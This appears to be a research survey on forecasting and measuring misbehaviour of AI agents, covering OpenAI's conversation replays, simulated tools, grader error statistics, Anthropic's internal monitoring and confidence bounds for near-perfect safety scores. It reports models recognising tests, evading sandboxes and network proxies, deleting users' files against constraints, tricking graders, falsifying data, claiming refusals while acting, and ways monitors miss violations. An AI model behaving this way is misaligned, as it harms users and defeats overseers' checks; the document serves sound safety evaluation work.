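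Users and their requests change from week to week, and OpenAI also updates the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The researchers could not separate these causes. Chance probably contributes too. The sample has about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from roughly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. A category with 5 violations per 100,000 turns would average less than one flag a week, so its weekly rate would vary even if nothing had changed.

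The researchers drew conversations from a long period to get broad coverage. They now think the most recent conversations may be a better choice, because these should be closer to what the new model will face. Variation in the rates also limits how accurate a forecast can be. If a rate changes by a factor of 1.5 during an ordinary month, a single-number forecast that is off by the same factor may be about as good as possible.

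### Whether models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell replays from real use. They gave a fresh copy of the model a finished session and asked whether it came from real traffic or an evaluation. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

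The model's reasoning showed a similar difference. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that its alignment might be being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. "Metagaming", which is any reasoning about how the developer oversees or grades the model, appeared in 0.84% to 76% of samples from traditional tests and in 0.12% of real traffic. On all three measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

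This is good evidence that replayed chats avoid most of the bias that recognition can cause. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the candidate reads earlier replies by a different model, and a capable candidate might notice the change of style.

A reply to a forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that failed tools and other surprises prompt a model to wonder whether it is being tested, in real use as well as in replays. If so, a replay without realistic tool errors could even show less awareness of being tested than real use.

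### Replaying a coding agent's work

Replaying a chat takes little more than the text of the conversation, but replaying a coding agent's session is harder because its tool calls depend on files and servers that have changed since the recording. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is supposed to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and let GPT-5.5 take the final turn. To help the simulator give realistic answers, they provided

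- the original session, so that it could repeat recorded results and failures;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

They then asked another model, based on GPT-5.4, to pick the real final turn when shown it alongside the simulated one. When the turn was simulated without the extra help, this judge mistook it for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. With all of the help, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

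A simulated result can pass a judge's inspection and still be wrong. For example, a simulator might return "backup complete" when the real server would have timed out. That result is just as believable, but it hides the loss of the user's files. The original recording is also least useful when the candidate does something the older model didn't do, which will often be the case with new kinds of violation. A better judge may also detect more differences. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, the simulated session won only 42% of the time.

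The violation rates are a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates in each category were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The replays forecast slightly more misalignment for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it mild. The rate at severity level 3, where serious misbehaviour begins, was 0.01% for both models. OpenAI also had people review groups of similar flagged sessions, and they found that GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own and to ignore limits the user had set on code changes. Developers can act on findings like these more easily than on a rate, since an agent that treats the user's files as its own may delete them.

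The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was a clearer warning. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the replays, and that monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. Users outside the company reported Sol's file deletions in July. The replays could not have given a rate for those users, and OpenAI had warned that the results did not directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the agent differently. For internal use, the replays correctly predicted an increase in level-3 actions, the type of violation that matters most here.

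### Replays of public conversations

Only developers have recent private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of the conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic. When the team compared two models on a category, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would do better 63.9% of the time.

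Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). 95% of the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although nobody had seen the behaviour when those conversations took place. Old conversations can evidently reveal a new fault if the request triggers it.

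The researchers associate six of the categories with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. The method's errors were about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample offered few situations in which an agent could mishandle a long task.

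Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty became about three times worse. A grader that sees only the confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

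Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from simulated audits with Petri, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This may mean that behavior in everyday chats can indicate how models behave when the stakes are high. But they point out that Petri's overall scores may instead depend largely on common, minor faults. They also concede that GPT-5.4 may favor OpenAI's own models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias.

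### What the forecasts can miss

The same graders score the replays and the real sessions, so the forecast and the measured rate can agree even when both are wrong. If a grader catches only half of all lies about tools, it will miss half in both replays and real use, and a forecast of half the true rate will look accurate. False alarms can also make an increase look proportionally smaller than it is. Suppose a grader catches every violation but also flags 10 harmless responses in every 100,000. If the true rate triples from 5 to 15 per 100,000, the recorded rate rises from 15 to 25, an increase of only two thirds.

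OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly at different rates for different models. Williams and colleagues reply that they used graders OpenAI had already validated for its system cards. For coding agents, OpenAI tested its monitor on 21 real sessions that people had rated at severity level 3, and the monitor caught 97.6% over repeated runs. It did worse on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers removed the relevant category from its instructions, it still rated 95% of level-3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3, and OpenAI's reviewers mainly read sessions rated 3 or 4.

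Many of the graders also read the model's reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive. If a future model reasoned less openly, the recorded rate would fall in both the replays and real use, and the forecast would still appear accurate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The chat results cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex and from developers' own applications. It also left out conversations from people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The forecasts may be just as accurate for these groups, but the study didn't test this. The missing attachments and Codex sessions are a serious gap for an agent that handles files, and the separate test on coding sessions covered only OpenAI's own staff.

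New models also attract new uses, which old conversations can't contain and which affect forecasts in the same way as task types missing from a test suite. If a forecast is exactly right for 90% of the sessions after a release, but the other 10% are of a new kind with ten times the old violation rate, the real rate will be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the forecast. Changes in the conversation mix caused only modest errors between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues warn that the errors may be larger after a sudden jump in capability. Using the latest conversations would help with gradual changes, but not with a completely new tool.

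The method also can't reliably measure very rare failures, because the replays may not include any. Even a failure at the method's limit of one in 200,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a set of 200,000 replays. The researchers suggest stratified sampling, but add that it would not help with failures that depend on new abilities and that old conversations don't trigger. They still recommend adversarial tests for those.

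Finally, OpenAI developed the method, held the data, wrote the graders and judged the results. It preregistered its forecasts, which made them easier to check than most safety claims, and it published corrections that weakened the evidence for its method. For example, the researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. But outsiders can't repeat the main test without the private conversations.

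The check after release can easily fail, as it did for the next release, GPT-5.5. OpenAI published its forecasts for that model in April 2026, warning that the pipeline was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the pipeline so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons in future, which will require keeping each version of the pipeline working until it has measured the real rates with it.

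## Measuring violations in real sessions and correcting simulated scores

Checking a forecast against real use requires the real violation rate, which developers can only estimate. Their logs cover part of the agent's use, their monitors check part of the logs, and people have time to read only a few of the flagged sessions. The resulting estimate can be as inaccurate as a simulated score.

### What a count of real violations leaves out

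Suppose a coding agent tries to delete files outside its task in 100 real sessions. The developer can't read 30 of them because of privacy rules. In another 20, the sandbox blocks the command, so the developer, who counts only successful deletions, leaves them out. In 10 more, the deletion looks harmless until the user needs the file a month later. If the monitor flags 80% of the remaining 40, the developer counts 32 violations, less than a third of the attempts.

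Leaving out private sessions can bias the measured violation rate, because they often differ from the others. OpenAI's replay study included no business accounts, for example, and companies may give agents more access than people at home do. If the violation rate is 0.1% in the 70% of sessions that a developer can read and 0.3% in the rest, the overall rate is 0.16%, but the developer's estimate would stay near 0.1% however many of the permitted logs it read.

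Whether a blocked action should count depends on what the rate is for. A deletion that the sandbox stops does no damage, but it shows what the agent would do without a sandbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how an early version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a trick similar to one that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had used in training. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have the weakness that the trick exploited. A count of successful escapes would have missed the attempt, so a developer should publish attempts and completed violations separately.

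Harm that shows up late makes new agents look safer than old ones. Suppose half of all harmful deletions are discovered within a month and the rest over the following year. An agent released a month ago will have about half the recorded rate of an equally dangerous agent released a year earlier. Quick signals from users don't solve this, and an agent can learn to exploit them, as Cursor's did.

Much of the published data comes from developers' own staff. Anthropic acknowledges that its employees' use may be less varied and less adversarial than its tests, so it may not reveal behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations. Outside users can also notice different faults. Before Claude Sonnet 5 was released, external testers complained that it used overeager workarounds when they had deliberately withheld a tool, which was not among the main themes in staff feedback.

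### When false alarms outnumber violations

A grader's sensitivity, Se, is the share of sessions with a violation that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of sessions without a violation that it leaves unflagged. In 100,000 sessions with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% flags 80 of the 100 sessions with violations. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,900, or about 100. In total it flags about 0.18% of sessions, and only 44% of its flags are right. The flagged share is nearly twice the true rate, although the grader judges 99.88% of sessions correctly.

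If q is the share of sessions that the grader flags, then

q = Se · V + (1 − Sp) · (1 − V),

and solving for the true rate gives

V = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With the numbers above, V = (0.0018 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), which gives the correct rate of 0.1%. The correction works only if the evaluator knows the grader's specificity very precisely. The table shows the corrected rate for different assumed values of the grader's accuracy when the grader flags 0.18% of sessions.

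| Assumed sensitivity | Specificity 99.8% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.03% | 0.11% | 0.26% |
| 80% | −0.03% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 90% | −0.02% | 0.09% | 0.20% |

An error of 10 points in the sensitivity changes the estimate by little more than a tenth, but an error of 0.1 points in the specificity can more than double it or make it negative, which is impossible for a rate. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 99,900 harmless sessions, while sensitivity applies only to the 100 with violations. For a rule that the agent breaks in 5% of sessions, the same specificity error would move the estimate only to 4.9% or 5.1%.

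People would have to check about 4,000 harmless sessions to measure the specificity to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence, and the table shows that this isn't precise enough. Measuring it to within 0.01 points would take nearly 400,000 sessions.

Having people read the flagged sessions takes much less work. If they read all 180 and confirm 80, this removes the false alarms, so the estimate no longer depends on specificity. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives the true count of 100. Developers still have to measure the sensitivity, which is difficult because the 20 missed violations are among 99,820 unflagged sessions. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have about an 18% chance of finding any. Developers therefore tend to test their monitors on violations they have planted or already know about, and the resulting sensitivity applies only to violations of that kind.

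### What Anthropic publishes from internal use

Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models, and the later system cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 refer to the same system. The system has two graders, both based on Claude Opus 4.6. The response grader receives only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. For most internal users, it checks every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, and 5% of other responses with extended reasoning that show signs of tool use. The context grader also receives what led up to the response. It checks a quarter of the exchanges in which an agent in the common software takes an action, much smaller shares of other traffic, and everything the response grader has flagged. Sampling a quarter of exchanges still reaches most long sessions. In a session with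 ten actions, the chance that the context grader checks at least one is 94% if the sampling is independent.

The context grader's sensitivity depends heavily on the violation and the text around it, so no single value of Se would describe it. The grader flagged 97% of runs in which a model with extended reasoning attempted a secret side task, and 87% of the violations in a harder benchmark. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless text before each of the harder violations, the grader flagged 63%. Adding another 200,000 tokens after the violation lowered this to 32%, though Anthropic considers this case less realistic because the grader reads a session at many points. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system and found one strategy that the context grader almost never caught.

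Each grader flags about 1% of internal traffic. A further stage discards 95% of the context grader's flags, and a summarising tool brings about 30 sessions a week to a researcher's attention. Anthropic tested the summarising tool by hiding five transcripts of staged attacks in a day's traffic, and the tool found four of them.

The system did worse at catching accidental damage. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. A grader flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later stage focuses on the most serious risks. For a coding agent that must not delete the wrong files, these misses matter more than the four successes out of five, because a system that is good at finding sabotage can still undercount careless deletions.

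The three system cards report the following. A completion is a single response from the model.

| Model | Published rate | Other findings from monitoring | Findings from the simulated audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Under 0.01% of monitored completions, for attempts to get round a network proxy | Retrying requests against instructions; an attempt to trick an automated grader | Fewer reckless and destructive actions than the two previous Opus models |
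| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | Rare attempts to get round a network proxy | Less reckless tool use than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Under 0.01% for getting round safety classifiers or network restrictions; under 0.01% for misleading accounts of how it reached an answer | Rarer attempts to get into a service illegitimately | Less reckless tool use; ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 |

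For none of the three models did monitoring find overtly malicious actions or deception over a long period.

The rate of 0.01% is an upper limit on the violations Anthropic found, so the true rate could be higher. It is about a hundred times lower than the share of traffic that the graders flag, so it presumably counts only violations that later stages and people confirmed, and those stages miss some. The rate also looks small because it is measured per completion, as rates per action do. If 0.01% of completions contain a violation, up to 2% of sessions with 200 completions could contain one.

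Some of the monitored sessions are not real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the traffic included evaluations, and that the attempts to get round the proxy happened during those. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 explains that staff used the model so little outside evaluations that monitoring was less informative than usual. Anthropic found Opus 4.8's worst actions less concerning than those of Mythos Preview, but warned that this may partly reflect how much less its staff had used Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, so earlier rates left some of that use out.

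### How the findings compare with the audits

In the simulated audits, one model invents situations for the model under test and another, the judge, scores the result. The Opus 5 audit had about 3,200 sessions based on roughly 1,600 descriptions of situations. The judge scores every session on several dozen measures, even when they hardly apply, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, and they can't be compared directly with a rate per completion.

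We can still compare the two sources on how models rank and what kinds of failure appear, and they mostly agree. In the audit, Opus 4.8 ignored users' constraints less than Opus 4.7 did. In monitored use, it also got around restrictions less often, except for restrictions on network access, where the two models were similar. Staff still reported that Opus 4.8 deleted files when the need to do so was debatable.

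Opus 5 found reasons not to follow explicit instructions in both the audit and monitored use. In one audit session, it received a reminder to get the user's explicit confirmation before deleting anything. It decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough and deleted 120 jobs. In monitored use, it had instructions not to fetch web pages with a certain command, but it reasoned that the rule did not really apply and used the command without telling the user. The monitoring gives some reason to believe that the weakness found in the audit is real.

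The sources agree less on honesty. Staff and external testers complained that Opus 5 made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and then retracted them. The audit found that Opus 5 misled users no more than earlier models did, apart from a small increase in one measure that could be due to chance. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card with internal records, and the review concluded that the draft understated how often Opus 5 retracted confident claims in trial use. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft.

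Realism may explain some of the differences. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely sessions were to be tests. The model easily told fully simulated audit sessions from 89 real ones. It had more trouble telling real sessions from those that continued recorded work in a sandbox with real tools.

Monitoring can also detect some behaviour that an audit never provokes. Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked in several separate contexts with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour, although the monitoring system detects it when it occurs. But the staff's normal use would not have triggered it, so monitoring that use would have missed it too.

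### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

To estimate the real violation rate from a simulated score, an evaluator has to run some of the same tasks in both settings. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few trustworthy results with many easily obtained predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sorting galaxies by shape. People label a small set of images, a computer model labels a much larger set, and researchers use the human labels to correct the model's bias. In agent tests, simulated runs are the predictions and real runs are the trustworthy results.

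Suppose an evaluator has N simulated runs, plus n tasks that the agent has performed both in reality and in simulation. Let Y_i be 1 if the real run of task i contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and let f_i be the same for a simulated run. The estimated real rate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i).

The first average is the simulated rate. The second is the average difference between real and simulated results on the paired tasks, which corrects the bias. If the two sets of tasks are separate random samples from the same mix, the standard error is

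SE(V̂) = √( s_f² / N + s_d² / n ),

where s_f² is the variance of the simulated results and s_d² is the variance of the differences.

For example, a coding agent deletes a wrong file in 0.5% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 400 paired tasks, it does so in 6 real runs and 2 simulated ones, and both simulated violations are on tasks where the real run also had one. The average difference is (6 − 2) / 400, or 1 percentage point. Adding this to the simulated 0.5% gives an estimated real rate of 1.5%, with a standard error of about 0.50 points. The 400 real runs alone also give 6 / 400 = 1.5%, but with a standard error of about 0.61 points.

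The two estimates agree because the simulated rate in the pairs was also 0.5%. If the agent had committed violations in 0.8% of the 10,000 simulated runs, the 400 tasks would look like an unusually safe sample, and adjusting for that would give a corrected estimate of 1.8%.

The gain is small considering the number of simulated runs. About 585 real runs alone would give the same standard error of 0.50 points, so adding the 10,000 simulated runs reduced the error as much as adding about 185 real ones would have. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would leave the standard error at almost 0.50, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the four real violations that the simulator failed to reproduce. The standard errors are also rough, because so few pairs determine them.

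The precision of the estimate depends on whether the simulated violations occur on the same tasks as the real ones. If only one of the two simulated violations had matched a real one, the estimate would still be 1.5%, but its standard error would be 0.61 points, no better than with real runs alone. If neither had matched, the standard error would be 0.71 points, which is worse than with real runs alone. In general, the method helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do.

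This condition is hard to meet when violations are rare. If every task carried the same 1.5% risk, chance would determine which real runs had violations, and even a perfect simulator couldn't predict them. A simulator is most useful when some tasks are much riskier than others and it can identify the riskier ones.

The same formula can correct a grader, with human verdicts as Y and the grader's flags as f. But the grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity is wrong about 0.12% of sessions, and only 0.1% contain violations. If people judged a random sample of sessions, using the flags in the formula would make the standard error about 10% larger than using the human verdicts alone, so people's time is better spent reading the flagged sessions.

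### A test with robot arms

Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each from a photograph. They tested two policies trained by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but the correction doesn't depend on how a policy was trained. They scored each run from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success), so the study measured performance, not safety.

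The researchers took a policy trained only to pick up a tomato and tested it on other objects. Across 60 paired objects, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average real score from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers calculated that simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval this narrow by over 25%. For the other policy, the general-purpose π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. The benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations.

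Then the researchers left out the starting position from which π0 did worst. π0 did well from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and adding simulations to the real trials was no longer better than using real trials alone. An agent that rarely breaks a rule could cause the same problem, because its real results would hardly vary.

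Two of their precautions would also be useful for language-model agents. When a policy made random choices, they used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs. They also ran each simulation from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores, so that the prediction would not depend on one lucky or unlucky run. An evaluator could copy the starting point of a real coding session into a simulator, run the agent from there 20 times, and use the share of runs with a violation as f_i.

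The paired tasks must be a random sample of the tasks the evaluator wants to know about. If the developer tries only safe-looking tasks on real systems, the average difference is a poor estimate for the dangerous ones. The extra simulated tasks must come from the same mix. The robot study met this condition only approximately, because its extra objects came from public collections of digital models, and the researchers removed those with no real counterpart in category or shape.

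The method also assumes that the real results are correct. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that when a video model simulates a robot and an automatic grader scores it, the score contains errors from both. It recommends checking such scores against paired real outcomes in clearly defined units. The real outcomes also need a reliable grader. Adding pairs won't recover violations that the grader misses in the real runs, just as OpenAI's replay study could not reveal errors in the graders it used on both sides. With 400 pairs, people can read every real session themselves.

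## What a near-perfect safety score can show

Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 test sessions with no recorded deletions of files outside its task. The agent may be careful, but it is also possible that the tasks gave it little reason to delete anything, that the evaluator counted something other than deletions, or that training taught the agent these particular tasks.

Perfect and near-perfect scores have become common. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model's release, reports a rate of 0.00% on a test of circumventing restrictions and 0.0% on the honeypot test. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt-injection tests from its system cards because recent models had saturated them, scoring so close to perfect that the tests hardly distinguished one model from another.

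| Explanation for a near-perfect score | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent is safe | Violations stay rare on harder tasks, on unfamiliar tasks and in real use, and the agent still finishes its work |
| The test is too easy | Agents known to be less safe also score near the maximum |
| The test measures the wrong thing | The agent does badly when an evaluator looks at its actions, or it avoids violations by doing little |
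| The agent has learned the test | The score falls on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty |

More than one explanation can be true at once. An agent may be safer than its predecessor and also have learned part of the test.

Other agents' scores show whether a test is too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs, so that test can detect a model that leaves its assigned task. If every released model passes, an evaluator can train a model to misbehave and see whether the test catches it. A metric can also saturate below 100% if ambiguous questions or inconsistent grading make the last few points unattainable. On one version of HealthBench, a test of health conversations, five OpenAI models from GPT-5.5 to Astra scored between 95.1 and 95.6 out of 100. On a version for clinicians, their scores ranged from 51.8 to 64.7.

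Evaluators can write new tasks to find out whether an agent has learned a test. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability on which a high score is a cause for concern. Astra scored 100% on the original, which uses older software flaws, but 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI suspected that the older flaws had appeared in training data, but the new ones may be harder, so a fair comparison needs old and new tasks of equal difficulty. A similar problem arises when an agent recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests that were in its training data.

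### How much zero violations can rule out

If each session has the same probability p of containing a violation, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 1,000 sessions without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 54,000 tasks, roughly the number OpenAI replayed to compare Astra with Sol, would contain 162 violations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need 300,000 clean sessions.

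OpenAI's replays also show how often a smaller test would produce a perfect score by luck. Astra received serious flags in 0.063% of tasks and Sol in 0.135%, about twice the rate. In a random sample of 1,000 such tasks, Astra would still receive no serious flags about 53% of the time and Sol about 26% of the time.

The upper bound is higher if the grader misses violations. If it catches 80% of them, zero flags in n sessions give a bound of about 3 / (0.8n), or 0.375% for 1,000 sessions. Even if the grader catches every violation, finding one raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

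Some researchers use a two-sided 95% interval, which puts the upper limit at about 3.7/n. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether agents make forbidden tool calls, and included legitimate requests as a control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls in 648 of these control runs. The paper reports this as 0.0% with an interval from 0 to 1%. Before rounding, the upper limit is about 0.57%. Publishing the interval is good practice because "0.0%" alone could describe 50 runs or 50,000.

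### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The 3/n rule assumes independent sessions, but many tests run a few scenarios many times. Apollo Research's test of falsified data labels is an extreme case. Astra occasionally falsified labels in the main runs, but never in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate for those further runs. This is strong evidence about one task with one kind of prompt, but it is very little evidence of whether Astra would falsify records in a different job.

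Statisticians often handle repeats with an effective sample size. If an evaluator runs each scenario m times, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0, repeats count in full. With ρ = 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, so only the number of scenarios matters. The table shows approximate upper bounds on the violation rate after 1,000 runs without a violation.

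| Scenarios and runs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.30% | 0.84% | 3.0% |
| 20 scenarios, 50 runs each | 0.30% | 3.2% | 13.9% |

When there are no violations, all the results are identical, so the evaluator can't estimate ρ from them. A reasonable substitute is the ρ estimated from less safe agents on the same test.

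Real benchmarks tend to fall between the extremes. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on emergencies in a simulated cockpit, using 73 tasks built from 12 templates and running each task three times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of its runs. If all runs had been independent with that chance of success, it would have succeeded in all three runs on 38% of tasks, but it did so on 53%. Across all the models, 31% of the combinations of model and task had both successes and failures, so the repeats added some information. These figures are for success, and violations may be more or less correlated across runs.

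Cartagena and Teixeira had the same problem, with three runs of each combination of settings. They acknowledge that their standard errors are too small. When they repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run from each combination, 13 of their 16 significant comparisons remained significant.

### What percentages near 100 hide

In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. That is an increase of less than 4 percentage points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If a later model dropped back to 96.23%, its score would still look good, but it would fail about 18 times as often as a model that scored 99.79%.

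Reporting the failure rate makes such changes easier to see. A report that gives the ratio of two failure rates should also give the counts, because a few failures can change the ratio a lot. If one model fails 18 times and another fails once in the same number of runs, one more failure by the second model cuts the ratio from 18 to 9.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

An agent can also get a near-perfect score on a test of what it knows and still act dangerously. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 328 sessions in which an agent did something risky with simulated tools. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

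The researchers used each session for three tests. In the first, models read a short description of the situation and classified the action as risky or not, and every model was right more than 98% of the time. In the second, the models read the full record of the session and identified the risk in 60.3% to 88.4% of cases. In the third, the models took over the session just before the risky action, and only 4.8% to 25.6% of their continuations were completely safe.

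Every description was of a risky action, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, which makes the 98% less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose sessions in which agents had already gone wrong and counted only the highest safety rating as a pass, so the low scores for acting are not estimates of ordinary behaviour. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

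Even so, the models could recognise risks that they failed to avoid. When a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed each proposed action, using a short description of the situation, the share of safe continuations rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models.

An agent's written answer can also differ from what it does in the same session. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models harmful requests, mostly with jailbreaks, in areas such as medicine, finance and law. In some sessions, the model refused in its final message but had already made the forbidden tool call. Even with instructions that stressed safety, this happened 219 times, at least once with every model. With instructions that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test that graded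 only the final message would have counted all these sessions as safe.

Some of these calls may be less serious than they sound. In four of the six areas, any call to a tool that opens sensitive data counted as forbidden, even though a model might open a record, realise what it contains and then refuse to pass it on. Opening the record would still be a privacy violation in many workplaces, but it differs from carrying out a request while claiming to refuse it.

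*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) found far fewer contradictions. Four models attempted 400 tool-use scenarios each, and only one of the 1,600 runs combined a refusal with an unsafe call. Verma and colleagues suggest that newer models, different scenarios or their strict definition could explain the difference. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included GPT-5.2. With neutral instructions, it contradicted itself in 21% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs and in none of its 400 runs in *RAIL Guard*.

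Contradictions were rare, but the agents still made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of the runs, almost always without refusing in words. Text scores were also a poor guide to which model acted more safely. GPT-5.3 failed a broad test of its written answers less often than GPT-5.2 did (9.4% compared with 17.0%), but it made unsafe tool calls more often (16.8% compared with 8.0%).

### Agents that are safe because they do not finish

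A coding agent that gives up at the first error will delete few files, so readers need a completion rate to interpret a violation rate. Yuan and colleagues report both for agents in a simulated cockpit. They count a run as compliant if the agent breaks no safety rule from the aircraft's handbook, and as successful if it also achieves all the goals.

| Model | Compliant runs | Successful runs | Compliant but incomplete runs |
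|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.5% | 59.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.3% | 72.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 90.4% | 58.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.9% | 12.3% | 67.6% |

Gemini is the safest model by compliance alone, with one violation in 219 runs compared with six for Sol. Even if all the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. But Sol finished 29 more runs safely, so a pilot choosing between them might well prefer Sol.

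In two thirds of all failed runs, the agent had achieved the most important goals and left out other steps. Leaving out a step can be dangerous, but it usually lowers the completion score without changing compliance. In one run, Qwen3.7-max read a warning of an electrical fire and ended the session on its next turn.

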